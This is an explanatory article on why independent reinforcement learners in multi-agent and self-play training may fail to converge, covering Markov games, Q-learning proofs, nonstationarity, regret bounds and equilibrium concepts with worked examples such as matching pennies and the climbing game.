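# Non-convergence of independent learners in multi-agent and self-play training

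## Markov games, Q-learning and self-play

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually learns to choose the actions that bring more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in one environment, such as two players of a board game or a team of warehouse robots. Mathematicians have proved that some learning methods lead a single agent to the best possible behaviour, given enough experience, but those proofs no longer apply when several agents learn at once. The agents may settle on poor behaviour, or they may keep changing their behaviour for as long as training lasts, which researchers call non-convergence.

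### One learner

The standard model of a single agent's problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in the same state, and stochastic otherwise.

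The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of the same reward now.

The Q-value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows some policy from there on. The Q-values of the best policy, Q*, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

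Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q*(s′, b)

Here r is the reward, P is the probability of landing in s′, the sum runs over all next states s′, and the maximum runs over all actions b available in s′. An agent can act optimally using Q* alone, by taking the action with the highest Q-value in every state. So when there are finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy is always optimal.

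Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives an example small enough to solve by hand. An agent moves along a corridor of three cells. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If x is the Q-value of stepping right from the middle cell, then x = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × x, which gives x ≈ 0.976. The unknown typically appears on both sides of the equation, which is why the usual methods find Q-values by repeated correction.

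Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in a 1989 doctoral thesis, makes those corrections from experience, without any knowledge of the probabilities. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each state and action. Each time it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, it changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracket is the gap between the new estimate from this one step and the current table entry, and the step size α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap to close. In the corridor, with a table full of zeros and α = 0.1, the first successful step from the middle cell to the right-hand cell raises the entry for that move from 0 to 0.1.

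Repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to any starting table of Q-values converges to Q*, because this update is a contraction: it brings any two tables closer together by at least a factor of γ. If the largest difference between matching entries of two tables is d, the maxima in the equation also differ by at most d. The rewards are the same for both tables and cancel, averaging over next states cannot widen the difference, and multiplying by γ shrinks it, so the updated tables differ by at most γd. With rewards between 0 and 1, Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, bound the error after k rounds by γ^k / (1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, this bound is about 0.05 after fifty rounds, on values that can be as high as 10. Q-learning samples only one random next state at a time, so each of its corrections is a noisy version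 of this update, and the noise has to average out. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that it does, with probability 1, if rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes for each entry have an infinite sum, so that any starting error can be corrected, and a finite sum of squares, so that the noise dies away. These results assume that the environment stays fixed. If the rewards or transition probabilities drifted, Q* would drift too.

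Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proves a version of this theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It covers a finite Markov decision process in which the agent follows a fixed policy that keeps trying every action in every state, with step sizes of 1/(t + 2)^ν for ν between 2/3 and 1. The fixed policy makes the formal proof easier, but Watkins and Dayan's proof doesn't require it. A single Q-learner can explore in almost any way, and change how it explores during training, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. The environment's transition probabilities and reward distributions, however, must stay fixed.

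A game like chess has far too many states to list in a table. Deep Q-learning, which researchers at DeepMind developed to play Atari video games, replaces the table with a neural network that takes in a state and outputs a Q-value for each action. The network is trained towards the same target as in Q-learning. To keep training steady, the learner draws random batches of past steps from a store called a replay buffer, and computes the targets with a second copy of the network that is updated only occasionally.

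Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, with or without a table of values. The agent plays, sees how much reward followed each action, and shifts the policy's parameters so that actions which did better than expected become more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017, is the most widely used of these methods. It removes the incentive to change an action's probability too much in one update, typically by more than about 20 per cent of its old value, so the agent can learn several times from the same batch of play without ruining a policy that worked. The convergence proof for tabular Q-learning covers neither Q-learning nor policy-gradient methods when they use neural networks, so a deep learner lacks that guarantee even when it is the only agent.

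### Several agents

Littman's 1994 paper *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* argued that Markov decision processes were the wrong model for agents that learn alongside one another. It proposed using Markov games, an older model that game theorists call stochastic games. A Markov game has a set of states and a set of actions for each agent. At each step, all agents act simultaneously. The current state and the agents' combined actions, called the joint action, determine the probabilities of the next state. Each agent receives its own reward, which also depends on the joint action. Littman's test case was a simplified soccer game on a four-by-five grid, in which two players each choose one of five moves per turn. Both players' moves affect where each player ends up and who has the ball.

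A Markov game with one agent is a Markov decision process, and one with a single state is a matrix game, which is a table of payoffs for each joint action. In a general Markov game, the agents' current Q-values for every joint action at a given state form a payoff table, called the stage game at that state. Littman's minimax-Q algorithm solves these stage games one at a time.

Games are classified by their rewards. In a zero-sum game, one agent's gain is the other's loss. In a common-payoff game, all agents receive the same reward. In a general-sum game, the rewards are neither exactly opposed nor identical. In the prisoner's dilemma, a well-known example, two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0.

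Matching pennies is the smallest interesting zero-sum game. Two players each lay down a coin. The row player wins if the coins match; otherwise the column player wins. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row: heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A best response is a policy that earns the most against given policies of the other agents. Suppose the column player shows heads with probability 0.6. Then the row player earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average by showing heads and −0.2 by showing tails, so the best response is to show heads every time. If the column player shows tails more often than heads, the best response is to show tails every time. If the column player shows each with probability 0.5, heads and tails both earn the row player 0 on average, so every policy is a best response.

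A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which each is a best response to the rest, so that no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. No cell of the table is one. From heads–heads the column player gains by switching to tails; the row player then gains by switching to tails as well; the column player goes back to heads, and the row player follows, which returns them to the start. The only equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time, and the average payoff is then 0. Rock-paper-scissors has the same character with three actions:

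| | Column: rock | Column: paper | Column: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row: rock | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Row: paper | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Row: scissors | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is to play each move a third of the time. If a player shifts to 40 per cent rock and 30 per cent each of the others, the opponent can gain an average of 0.1 per round by always playing paper. Every finite Markov decision process has an optimal deterministic policy, but in both games an opponent who has worked out a deterministic policy wins every round. Ordinary Q-learning ends by choosing the highest-valued action, so it is designed to find a deterministic policy, whereas the equilibrium in these games is random.

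John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if the players may randomise. An equilibrium need not be unique or good. Suppose two agents play a common-payoff game in which each chooses left or right, and both earn 10 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Left–left and right–right are both equilibria. It is also an equilibrium for both to toss a coin and earn 5 on average, since neither can do better alone while the other is tossing. Looser notions include the coarse correlated equilibrium, which allows the agents' choices to depend on a shared signal, and the quantal response equilibrium, which lets them respond to each other imperfectly.

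The same definitions apply to Markov games with many states. If all the other agents follow fixed policies that depend only on the state, one agent's problem is an ordinary Markov decision process whose transition probabilities and rewards account for the others' behaviour. A best response is an optimal policy of that process.

### What a learner observes, and whom it faces

An agent in a Markov game can run Q-learning as though it were alone or take the other agents into account. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, made the first well-known comparison, using simulated hunters that chased randomly moving prey across a grid. Independent hunters each ran their own Q-learning and exchanged nothing, while cooperating hunters shared observations, records of whole hunts, or learned policies. When a capture required two hunters at once, the independent hunters did worse. Tan wrote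 that the trouble was "that they ignore each other", since an independent hunter could not tell whether its partner was nearby or far away. Hunters that could also sense their partner learned more slowly at first, because they had many more states to explore, but later overtook the independent hunters.

The terms "independent learner" and "joint-action learner" come from Claus and Boutilier (1998), *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. An independent learner keeps Q-values only for its own actions and treats everything else, including the other agents, as part of the environment. A joint-action learner observes the other agents' actions and keeps a Q-value for every joint action. In the left–right game, an independent learner has two Q-values to learn and a joint-action learner has four. While the partner is still choosing at random, both of the independent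 learner's Q-values approach 5, the average of 10 and 0, so it has no basis for preferring either direction. The joint-action learner learns that matching gives a reward of 10 and failing to match gives 0, but to choose an action it must also estimate how often the partner goes left. Claus and Boutilier have it make this estimate by counting the partner's past choices, then weight its four Q-values accordingly.

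Independent learning is attractive mainly because it takes little computation. Ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions in every state, but an independent learner considers only its own five. It also doesn't need to observe the other agents' actions, which is impossible in many applications.

In self-play, an agent trains with or against copies of itself, past versions of itself, or other agents that learn by the same method. A well-known example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Self-play gives the agent an opponent of similar strength at every stage and requires no human games. It is often combined with independent learning, as when two Q-learners of the same design play each other and neither records the other's moves, but either can occur without the other.

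Littman trained two Q-learners against each other on the soccer game, though he called such simultaneous training "not mathematically justified". He wrote that the theory of decision processes assumes a stationary environment, and so one with no other adaptive agents. An independent learner's environment includes its partner or opponent, which is also updating its Q-values, partly in response to what the first learner has just done. The rewards and transition probabilities that the first learner faces therefore shift during training, and Q* shifts with them, so the single-agent convergence proof, which requires a fixed environment, does not apply. Claus and Boutilier concluded that convergence is no longer guaranteed, though they allowed that plain Q-learning can still succeed if each agent's strategy eventually settles. That leaves the questions of whether and where agents that learn together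 settle, and in which games this can be proved in advance.

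## Why a learner's environment changes when others learn

The Markov decision process that an agent faces while all the others keep their policies fixed is its induced decision process. Let r(s, a, u) be the agent's reward when it takes action a in state s and the others take the joint action u. Let π(u | s) be the probability that the others take u in that state, which is the product of their individual probabilities. Garrido-Merchán gives the rewards and transition probabilities of the induced process as two averages, as do Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*:

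r̄(s, a) = Σ π(u | s) · r(s, a, u)

P̄(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(u | s) · P(s′ | s, a, u)

Both sums run over every joint action u. In the three-cell corridor, for example, a step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8. If a second agent holds the door to the right-hand cell shut half the time, the step from the middle cell succeeds with probability 0.4. The average reward for that step falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the chance of staying put rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The Q-value now satisfies x = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 × x, which gives x ≈ 0.870 instead of 0.976.

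The door-holder may choose at random, but as long as its probabilities stay the same, Q-learning's convergence proof applies and the learner finds a best response. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) likewise notes that single-agent algorithms suffice when the other agents do not learn.

When the other agents learn, π changes, and r̄, P̄ and Q* change with it, even though the rules of the game, r and P, stay the same. Researchers call this nonstationarity. It does little harm in the corridor, because stepping right remains the best action whatever the door-holder does, but in other games the best action changes.

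### Matching pennies against a moving opponent

Suppose the learner is the row player in matching pennies, who wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Each round is treated as a separate problem, so an action's Q-value is its average payoff. Against an opponent who shows heads 70 per cent of the time, heads is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 and tails is worth −0.4, so the learner converges on showing heads every time. If the opponent then shifts to 30 per cent heads, the two values swap. The learner now loses 0.4 per round on average, the worst result any policy could get, while showing tails every time would win 0.4.

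As the learner converges on always showing heads, the opponent gains an incentive to show tails more often, because it wins more often by doing so.

How fast the learner recovers depends on its step sizes, which must shrink for the single-agent proof to apply. With a step size of 1/n on the n-th visit, each Q-value is the average of all past payoffs. A learner that has played heads 1,000 times against the 70 per cent opponent must play it another 1,000 times against the 30 per cent opponent before its estimate falls from 0.4 even to 0. A constant step size of 0.1 closes nine-tenths of the gap between the estimate and the new average payoff in 22 plays, but the estimate then keeps fluctuating by about 0.2 either way, even against an opponent whose strategy is fixed. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues rank methods for coping with changing opponents by sophistication, from ignoring the change, through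 forgetting old experience, up to modelling how the opponents reason. A constant step size is a simple form of forgetting.

### The step of the proof that fails

In multi-agent training, the Bellman update is still a contraction at every moment, as in the single-agent proof, because it applies the same r̄ and P̄ to any two tables of Q-values.

The proof breaks at the next step, which applies the contraction again and again towards the same Q*. If the others' policies have changed between rounds, the next update pulls towards a different table. Suppose Q* moves by at most δ per round, and measure the error as the largest gap between the learner's table and the current Q*. Then:

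new error ≤ γ · old error + δ

In the single-agent case, the drift δ is 0 and the error shrinks to zero. With a constant drift, the inequality guarantees only that the error eventually falls to about δ / (1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, a drift of 0.05 per round can sustain an error of 0.5. If the drift shrinks to zero, so does the error, so a learner will converge if its partners eventually settle.

A proof that independent learners converge must also show that their partners' policies settle. Agent A's Q-values converge if agent B's policy settles, and B's policy settles if B's Q-values converge. B's Q-values converge if A's policy settles, and A's policy settles if A's Q-values converge, so a proof that assumes any one of these outcomes is circular.

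Shrinking the step sizes does not break the circle either, because a learner that picks its highest-valued action can abruptly change its behaviour after a tiny correction. Suppose A values heads at 0.01 and tails at 0, and so always shows heads. Lowering the value of heads by 0.02 makes A always show tails. For B, who wins when the coins differ, the value of heads then rises from −1 to +1 and the value of tails falls from +1 to −1, so a change of 0.02 in A's table changes B's targets by 2.

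Independent learners can still converge when single-agent convergence proofs do not apply to them. *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (Chu, Gao and Zhang, 2026) studies learners that do not know they have rivals, such as firms that choose how much to produce while watching only the market price. Each firm fits a model of how the price responds to its own output and treats everything else as noise. The model is wrong, but its fitted parameters absorb the rivals' average effect, so each firm plays a noisy best response to its rivals' past play. The firms provably reach the Nash equilibrium if a stability condition holds. In simulations where the equilibrium was not globally stable, the learners could oscillate indefinitely. The proof works because it analyses all the learners together. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang,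 2022) uses the same approach to prove convergence in zero-sum games for agents that update their Q-values more slowly than their estimates of the opponent.

### Old experience in the replay buffer

Deep Q-learning adds another difficulty because its replay buffer contains past steps that reflect how the other agents used to behave. Suppose half the buffer comes from play against the 70 per cent opponent and half from play against the 30 per cent one. Heads and tails then both average 0, so the learner does not learn to prefer tails, although tails is worth +0.4 against its current opponent.

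Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) described this problem in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and tested two remedies. One is importance sampling, in which the learner stores the probability of the other agents' actions at the time they took them, and later weights each step by the current probability of those actions divided by the stored one. If the opponent showed heads 70 per cent of the time when the data was stored and now does so 30 per cent of the time, a step in which it showed heads gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43, and one in which it showed tails gets 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.33. The weighted average payoff for heads is then −0.4, which is correct for the current opponent. This method requires the training program to know every agent's policy, the kind of access that centralised critics (value networks that take in all the agents' actions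 during training) also rely on.

The other remedy is a fingerprint, a label in the network's input that indicates how old a step is. Foerster and colleagues used the training iteration and the exploration rate, the share of actions the agents were choosing at random at the time. The network can then learn different Q-values for different stages of training. Giving it the other agents' entire networks as input would in principle make its problem stationary again, but that input would be far too large.

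The test used small battles in the video game StarCraft, with three or five marines on each side. A separate learner controlled each marine on one side, and the game's built-in AI controlled the other. Plain replay, despite its stale data, beat no replay in every case. Without a buffer, the networks overfitted to their own recent behaviour once exploration had nearly stopped. Importance sampling helped slightly, and only in networks without memory. As the agents became less random, most importance weights shrank towards zero and a few steps dominated the training. Fingerprints helped much more. Networks with memory gained less from them, and in the three-marine battles neither remedy helped these networks, apparently because they could already tell from the agents' erratic moves that a step came from early in training. Stale data does harm training, but in these battles discarding it all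 did more harm. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives fingerprints as a remedy.

### Random rewards, hidden memory and hostile opponents

Nonstationarity is easy to confuse with ordinary randomness. If an opponent shows heads with a fixed probability of 70 per cent, the learner's payoffs still vary between +1 and −1, but averaging over more rounds gives a better estimate of each action's expected payoff. If the opponent's strategy is drifting, averaging over more rounds includes more outdated ones, and the estimate can get worse.

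An opponent can also seem to change when it is following a fixed rule that depends on past moves. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the strategy tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A learner with no memory finds that defecting sometimes earns 5 and sometimes 1, depending on what it did the round before. If the state includes the learner's own last move, the learner faces a Markov decision process with two states. With γ = 0.9, always cooperating is worth 30 and always defecting 14. Garrido-Merchán states the general rule that if the others' policies depend on a finite memory, the learner's problem is an ordinary decision process when the state includes that memory, and a problem with hidden state when the learner cannot observe it.

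A learning algorithm is a fixed rule that uses its memory of past experience to produce a policy. One could therefore treat playing against a Q-learning opponent as a hidden-state problem, but the hidden state would include the opponent's whole Q-table, or every weight of its neural network.

Unlike an adversary that can change arbitrarily, other learners change in response to their own rewards, and often gradually. Theorists have studied such adversaries closely because a method that coped with every possible opponent would also cope with learning ones. In Markov games, however, they have found that no method can do well against every opponent by the usual standard.

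### Limits on learning against arbitrary opponents

Learners are usually judged by regret, which is how much less they score in total than the best single policy would have scored in hindsight. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) gives an example in which an opponent plays rock for the first half of a long series of games and paper for the second half. Always playing paper wins the first half and ties the second, for an average of 0.5 per game, while the equilibrium strategy averages 0. A learner with low regret must average close to 0.5. In games with a single state, standard algorithms achieve low regret against any opponent.

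With many states, learning can take exponentially long. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) considers a learner that sees states and rewards but not its opponent's actions. In the paper's hard case, which works like a combination lock, the learner makes H moves per episode and earns the high reward only if every move is right. At each step it is in one of two rooms, one of which is on the winning path. The correct sequence of moves stays the same across episodes, but the opponent randomly relabels the rooms in each one, so the learner cannot tell whether it is still on the path. The final reward is its only clue, and it must in effect try the 2^H possible sequences one by one, which is about a million when H is 20. Any algorithm's regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of episodes K until K is of the order of 2^H.

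Seeing the opponent's actions does not remove the difficulty. Liu and colleagues prove a similar exponential bound for an opponent whose policy never changes but can depend on everything that has happened in the episode. Such an opponent can choose its moves so that the game imitates any problem with hidden state, and some of those problems take exponentially many attempts to learn. They prove another exponential bound for an opponent that draws one of just H memoryless policies at random before each episode. If the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, the learner can keep its regret against the best memoryless policy to the order of √K, but no efficient algorithm can do this if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true.

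The difficulty seems to come mainly from changes in the transitions, P̄, rather than in the rewards. Liu and colleagues note that several known algorithms achieve low regret when an adversary can change only the rewards. An opponent that changes P̄ also changes which states the learner reaches, and so what it can learn. Yorulmaz and colleagues describe a related result in which independent learners keep regret low if they affect one another's rewards but not one another's transitions.

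A learner can do better against an easier benchmark. Tian and colleagues use the game's minimax value, which is the average the learner could secure against the strongest opponent (0 in matching pennies). Over K episodes, their algorithm's total shortfall grows no faster than about K^(2/3), so its average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) improves the rate to about √K, against arbitrary opponents and a somewhat stricter benchmark. In the long run, a learner that meets this standard averages at least about the minimax value, but it may never exploit a weak opponent.

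Ordinary regret can also mislead when opponents react, because it assumes their moves would have stayed the same. Suppose a learner cooperates with tit-for-tat for 100 rounds and earns 300. Tit-for-tat cooperated every time, so in hindsight constant defection seems worth 500. But tit-for-tat would have retaliated from the second round on, and the learner would have earned 5 + 99 = 104. Policy regret, which *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) applies to Markov games, compares the learner's total with what the other strategy would really have earned. It is a fairer measure against other learners, but *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) describes an earlier proof that no algorithm can keep it low against opponents with unlimited memory.

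These limits apply to a learner that must be prepared for any opponent. In self-play, as Tian and colleagues point out, the designer chooses the algorithm that every player runs, so a worst-case opponent never appears. Several proofs that self-play can find an approximate equilibrium rely on the players keeping their regret low, measured against the same hindsight standard that a learner cannot meet when it may face any opponent.

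## What it means for several learners to converge

A single Q-learner converges when its Q-values approach Q*. With several learners, researchers use "convergence" for at least four outcomes. The policies may settle, which is called last-iterate convergence. The average of the policies over training, called the time average, may settle while the current policies keep changing. The agents' average payoffs may settle. Or each agent's average regret may fall to zero, so that in hindsight no fixed action would have earned it noticeably more per round.

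Suppose the players in matching pennies keep cycling through best responses, visiting all four cells of the table in turn. The row player wins two of every four rounds, so the average payoff is 0, as in equilibrium. Each player shows heads half the time, which is the equilibrium frequency. Always showing heads, or always showing tails, would also have averaged 0, so neither player has any regret. Average play, average payoffs and regret have all converged, yet in every round each player holds a deterministic policy that a prepared opponent would beat every time.

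Exploitability measures this weakness. Let V(x, y) be the row player's average payoff when the players use policies x and y in a zero-sum game, and let V* be the minimax value. Then:

exploitability of x = V* − min V(x, y′)

The minimum runs over all the column player's policies y′. In matching pennies, a policy that shows heads with probability p has exploitability |2p − 1|, which is 1 for always showing heads and 0 for tossing a fair coin. Adding the two players' exploitabilities cancels V* and gives the duality gap:

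gap(x, y) = max V(x′, y) − min V(x, y′)

The gap is zero exactly when x and y form a Nash equilibrium. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) notes that the learners' latest policies approach the set of equilibria if and only if their gap goes to zero.

Garrido-Merchán ran 20,000 rounds of fictitious play on matching pennies, with each player best-responding to the frequencies of the other's past moves. By the end, each player had shown heads 50.25 per cent of the time, so the average policies had an exploitability of 0.005. The current policies were still deterministic, with an exploitability of 1, the worst possible.

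The difference matters because developers usually deploy the last network from training. To deploy the average instead, they must keep past networks and draw one at random for each game, or train another network to imitate all past play. Averaging the networks' weights does not work, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights.

### What low regret delivers

Regret has a precise link to equilibrium when agents play the same one-shot game repeatedly. Let r(a, u) be an agent's payoff when it plays a and the others play u, and let a_t and u_t be the actions in round t. The agent's regret after T rounds is:

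regret = max Σ [ r(b, u_t) − r(a_t, u_t) ]

The sum is over the rounds, and the maximum is over the agent's own actions b. The agent has no regret if this total, divided by T, is at most zero in the limit as T grows. Multiplicative weights, which plays each action with a probability that grows exponentially with that action's past payoffs, achieves this against any opponent.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution σ over joint actions in which, for every agent and every fixed action b:

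Σ σ(a, u) · r(b, u) ≤ Σ σ(a, u) · r(a, u)

A distribution σ over joint actions is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by committing in advance to one action while the others play as σ dictates. The no-regret theorem states that if every agent has no regret, the record of joint actions converges to the set of these equilibria. To see why, let σ(a, u) be the share of rounds in which an agent played a and the others played u. The agent's gain from committing to b is then its average regret for not having played b, so if no agent's average regret exceeds 0.01, no commitment gains more than 0.01. The record may keep moving within the set without settling on one equilibrium.

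In two-player zero-sum games a stronger conclusion holds. If both players have low average regret, their average policies are close to a Nash equilibrium. The row player's average regret is the best payoff available against the column player's average policy, minus the row player's actual average payoff. The column player's average regret is that same average payoff, minus the least that the row player's average policy could earn. Adding the two regrets cancels the actual payoff and leaves the duality gap of the average policies. If each player's average regret is 0.01, the gap is 0.02, so neither player can gain more than 0.02 by deviating from the average policies.

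Players' average policies can converge to an equilibrium even when their average payoffs do not converge to the equilibrium payoffs. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, give a game in which two players earn something only if both choose left or both choose right. Left–left pays 1 to the row player and √2 to the column player, and right–right pays √2 and 1. If fictitious play starts with a mismatch, both players always switch at the same time, so they never match. The frequencies of their choices converge to an equilibrium that would pay each player 0.59 per round if they randomised independently, but they earn 0 in every round. Fictitious play can therefore leave large regret. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk also show that when players have no regret, average payoffs approach equilibrium payoffs whenever average policies approach equilibrium.

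A correlated equilibrium is more demanding than a coarse one. If a mediator draws a joint action from σ and privately tells each agent its own part, σ is a correlated equilibrium when no agent gains by disobeying after hearing its instruction. In rock-paper-scissors, a mediator could always give both players the same move, chosen uniformly at random. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium, because every fixed action averages 0, as obedience does. But a player told to play rock knows that the opponent will play rock and would win with paper, so it is not a correlated equilibrium. Learners reach the set of correlated equilibria if they eliminate swap regret, which measures what an agent would have gained by replacing one of its actions with another every time it played the first.

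A quantal response equilibrium arises when the agents never stop exploring. Each agent plays action a with a probability proportional to exp(λ · Q(a)), where Q(a) is the action's value against the others' current policies and λ sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. At equilibrium, applying this rule leaves every agent's policy unchanged. Garrido-Merchán gives an example of a zero-sum game in which both players choose their first action with probability 0.4 at the Nash equilibrium. The quantal response probabilities are 0.489 and 0.391 at λ = 1, and 0.404 and 0.396 at λ = 20. When λ is small enough, the response rule is a contraction, so the policies converge to a single equilibrium when the rule is applied repeatedly, though usually not to the Nash equilibrium.

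### Getting the last policy to settle

Follow-the-regularised-leader is a family of no-regret methods that includes multiplicative weights. Each method chooses the policy that maximises past payoff minus a penalty for being too deterministic. *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) proves that if these methods settle on a single point, it is a Nash equilibrium. But they often don't settle. *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) shows that the continuous-time version reliably converges only to strict equilibria, in which every player has exactly one best response. Strict equilibria are always deterministic, so matching pennies, which has no deterministic equilibrium, has none.

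Changing the update rule can make the players' last policies converge in zero-sum games. Optimistic methods count the latest payoffs twice and subtract the previous ones, to anticipate how the opponent's policy will change. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) lists optimistic gradient descent among the methods whose last policies converge in such games, whereas several variants of multiplicative weights fail. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, convert guarantees about average policies into guarantees about last policies. Each player plays the running average of the policies its learning algorithm has proposed. Because payoffs are linear, the player can then work out what the algorithm would have observed if the players had used the proposed policies themselves. The conversion covers two-player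 games and larger games built from pairwise interactions.

Getting the last policy to converge takes more rounds when a player sees only its own payoffs, as an independent learner does. *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that the last policy's error in zero-sum games can then shrink no faster than about T^(−1/4), compared with T^(−1/2) for the average policy. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 100 million rounds at the first rate and 10,000 at the second. As one player nears equilibrium, the other player's choice of action has less effect on its own payoff, so the other player learns less from each round. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) recovers the T^(−1/2) rate for players who also see their opponent's actions.

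### Dominated actions without regret

An action is strictly dominated if some alternative earns more whatever the others do, so a sensible player never uses it. A coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk found examples, and Boone and Mertikopoulos adapted one into the symmetric game below. The table gives the row player's payoffs.

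| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | −1/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Suppose that in a two-player game, action A always earns 1/3 more than B, and C always earns 1/3 more than D. The players choose B–B in half the rounds and D–D in the other half, earning 2/3 each time. A player who had always chosen A would have earned 1 against B and 0 against D, an average of 1/2, and always choosing C would have earned the same. Both players therefore have negative regret, even though they use only dominated actions. Regret is measured only against fixed actions, so it doesn't include what they would gain by switching from B to A and from D to C.

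The coordination also depends on shared history. If each player sampled independently from its own average policy, half B and half D, the players would mismatch half the time and average only 1/6.

This example limits what the theorem can guarantee, but it does not describe how typical learners behave. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that a large class of no-regret rules eliminates dominated actions in two-player games. This class includes regret matching, which plays actions in proportion to how much the player regrets not having used them. However, *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) shows that the coarse correlated set is the smallest that can be guaranteed for no-regret learners in general, even when they must compete with a benchmark that sometimes changes its action.

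### Settling on a poor equilibrium

Learners can converge in every sense and still do badly. In Claus and Boutilier's climbing game, agent A picks a row, agent B picks a column, and both receive the same payoff.

| | b0 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| a1 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| a2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best joint action is a0–b0, which earns 11. Early in training, though, each agent's partner explores at random, so agent A averages −6.3 from a0, −7.7 from a1 and 3.7 from a2, while B averages −6.3 from b0, −5.7 from b1 and 1.7 from b2. Both learn to avoid their half of the best joint action, and they start out at a2–b2, which earns 5.

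From there, they move to a1–b1 in two steps. Against a2, b1 earns 6 and b2 earns 5, but b1 earns −30 whenever A explores a0. If A divides its exploration evenly, B prefers b1 only once A explores in less than 8 per cent of rounds. With B on b1, A prefers a1 to a2 once B explores in less than about 5 per cent of rounds. They then earn 7 and stay at a1–b1, because neither gains by changing its action alone. A would prefer a0 to a1 only if B played b0 in at least about 47 per cent of rounds.

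Joint-action learners can learn that a0–b0 has a payoff of 11, but they also tend to get stuck, because they weight that payoff by how often the partner plays its part, which is rarely. Claus and Boutilier state as a theorem that both kinds of learner reach an equilibrium in repeated common-payoff games if exploration fades and every action is still tried infinitely often. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: a critical survey*, treat it as a conjecture because the argument is informal. Even if it holds, the learners may not reach the best equilibrium.

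*Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this failure relative overgeneralisation, in which agents choose a worse equilibrium because its actions do better on average against arbitrary partners. Claus and Boutilier's penalty game isolates the effect. Its joint actions a0–b0 and a2–b2 give a reward of 10, a1–b1 gives 2, a0–b2 and a2–b0 give a penalty k, which is zero or negative, and the rest give 0. When k is negative, the three pairs with positive rewards are all equilibria. With k = −100, a0 and a2 average −30 against a random partner and a1 averages 0.67, so learners end up at a1–b1 with a reward of 2.

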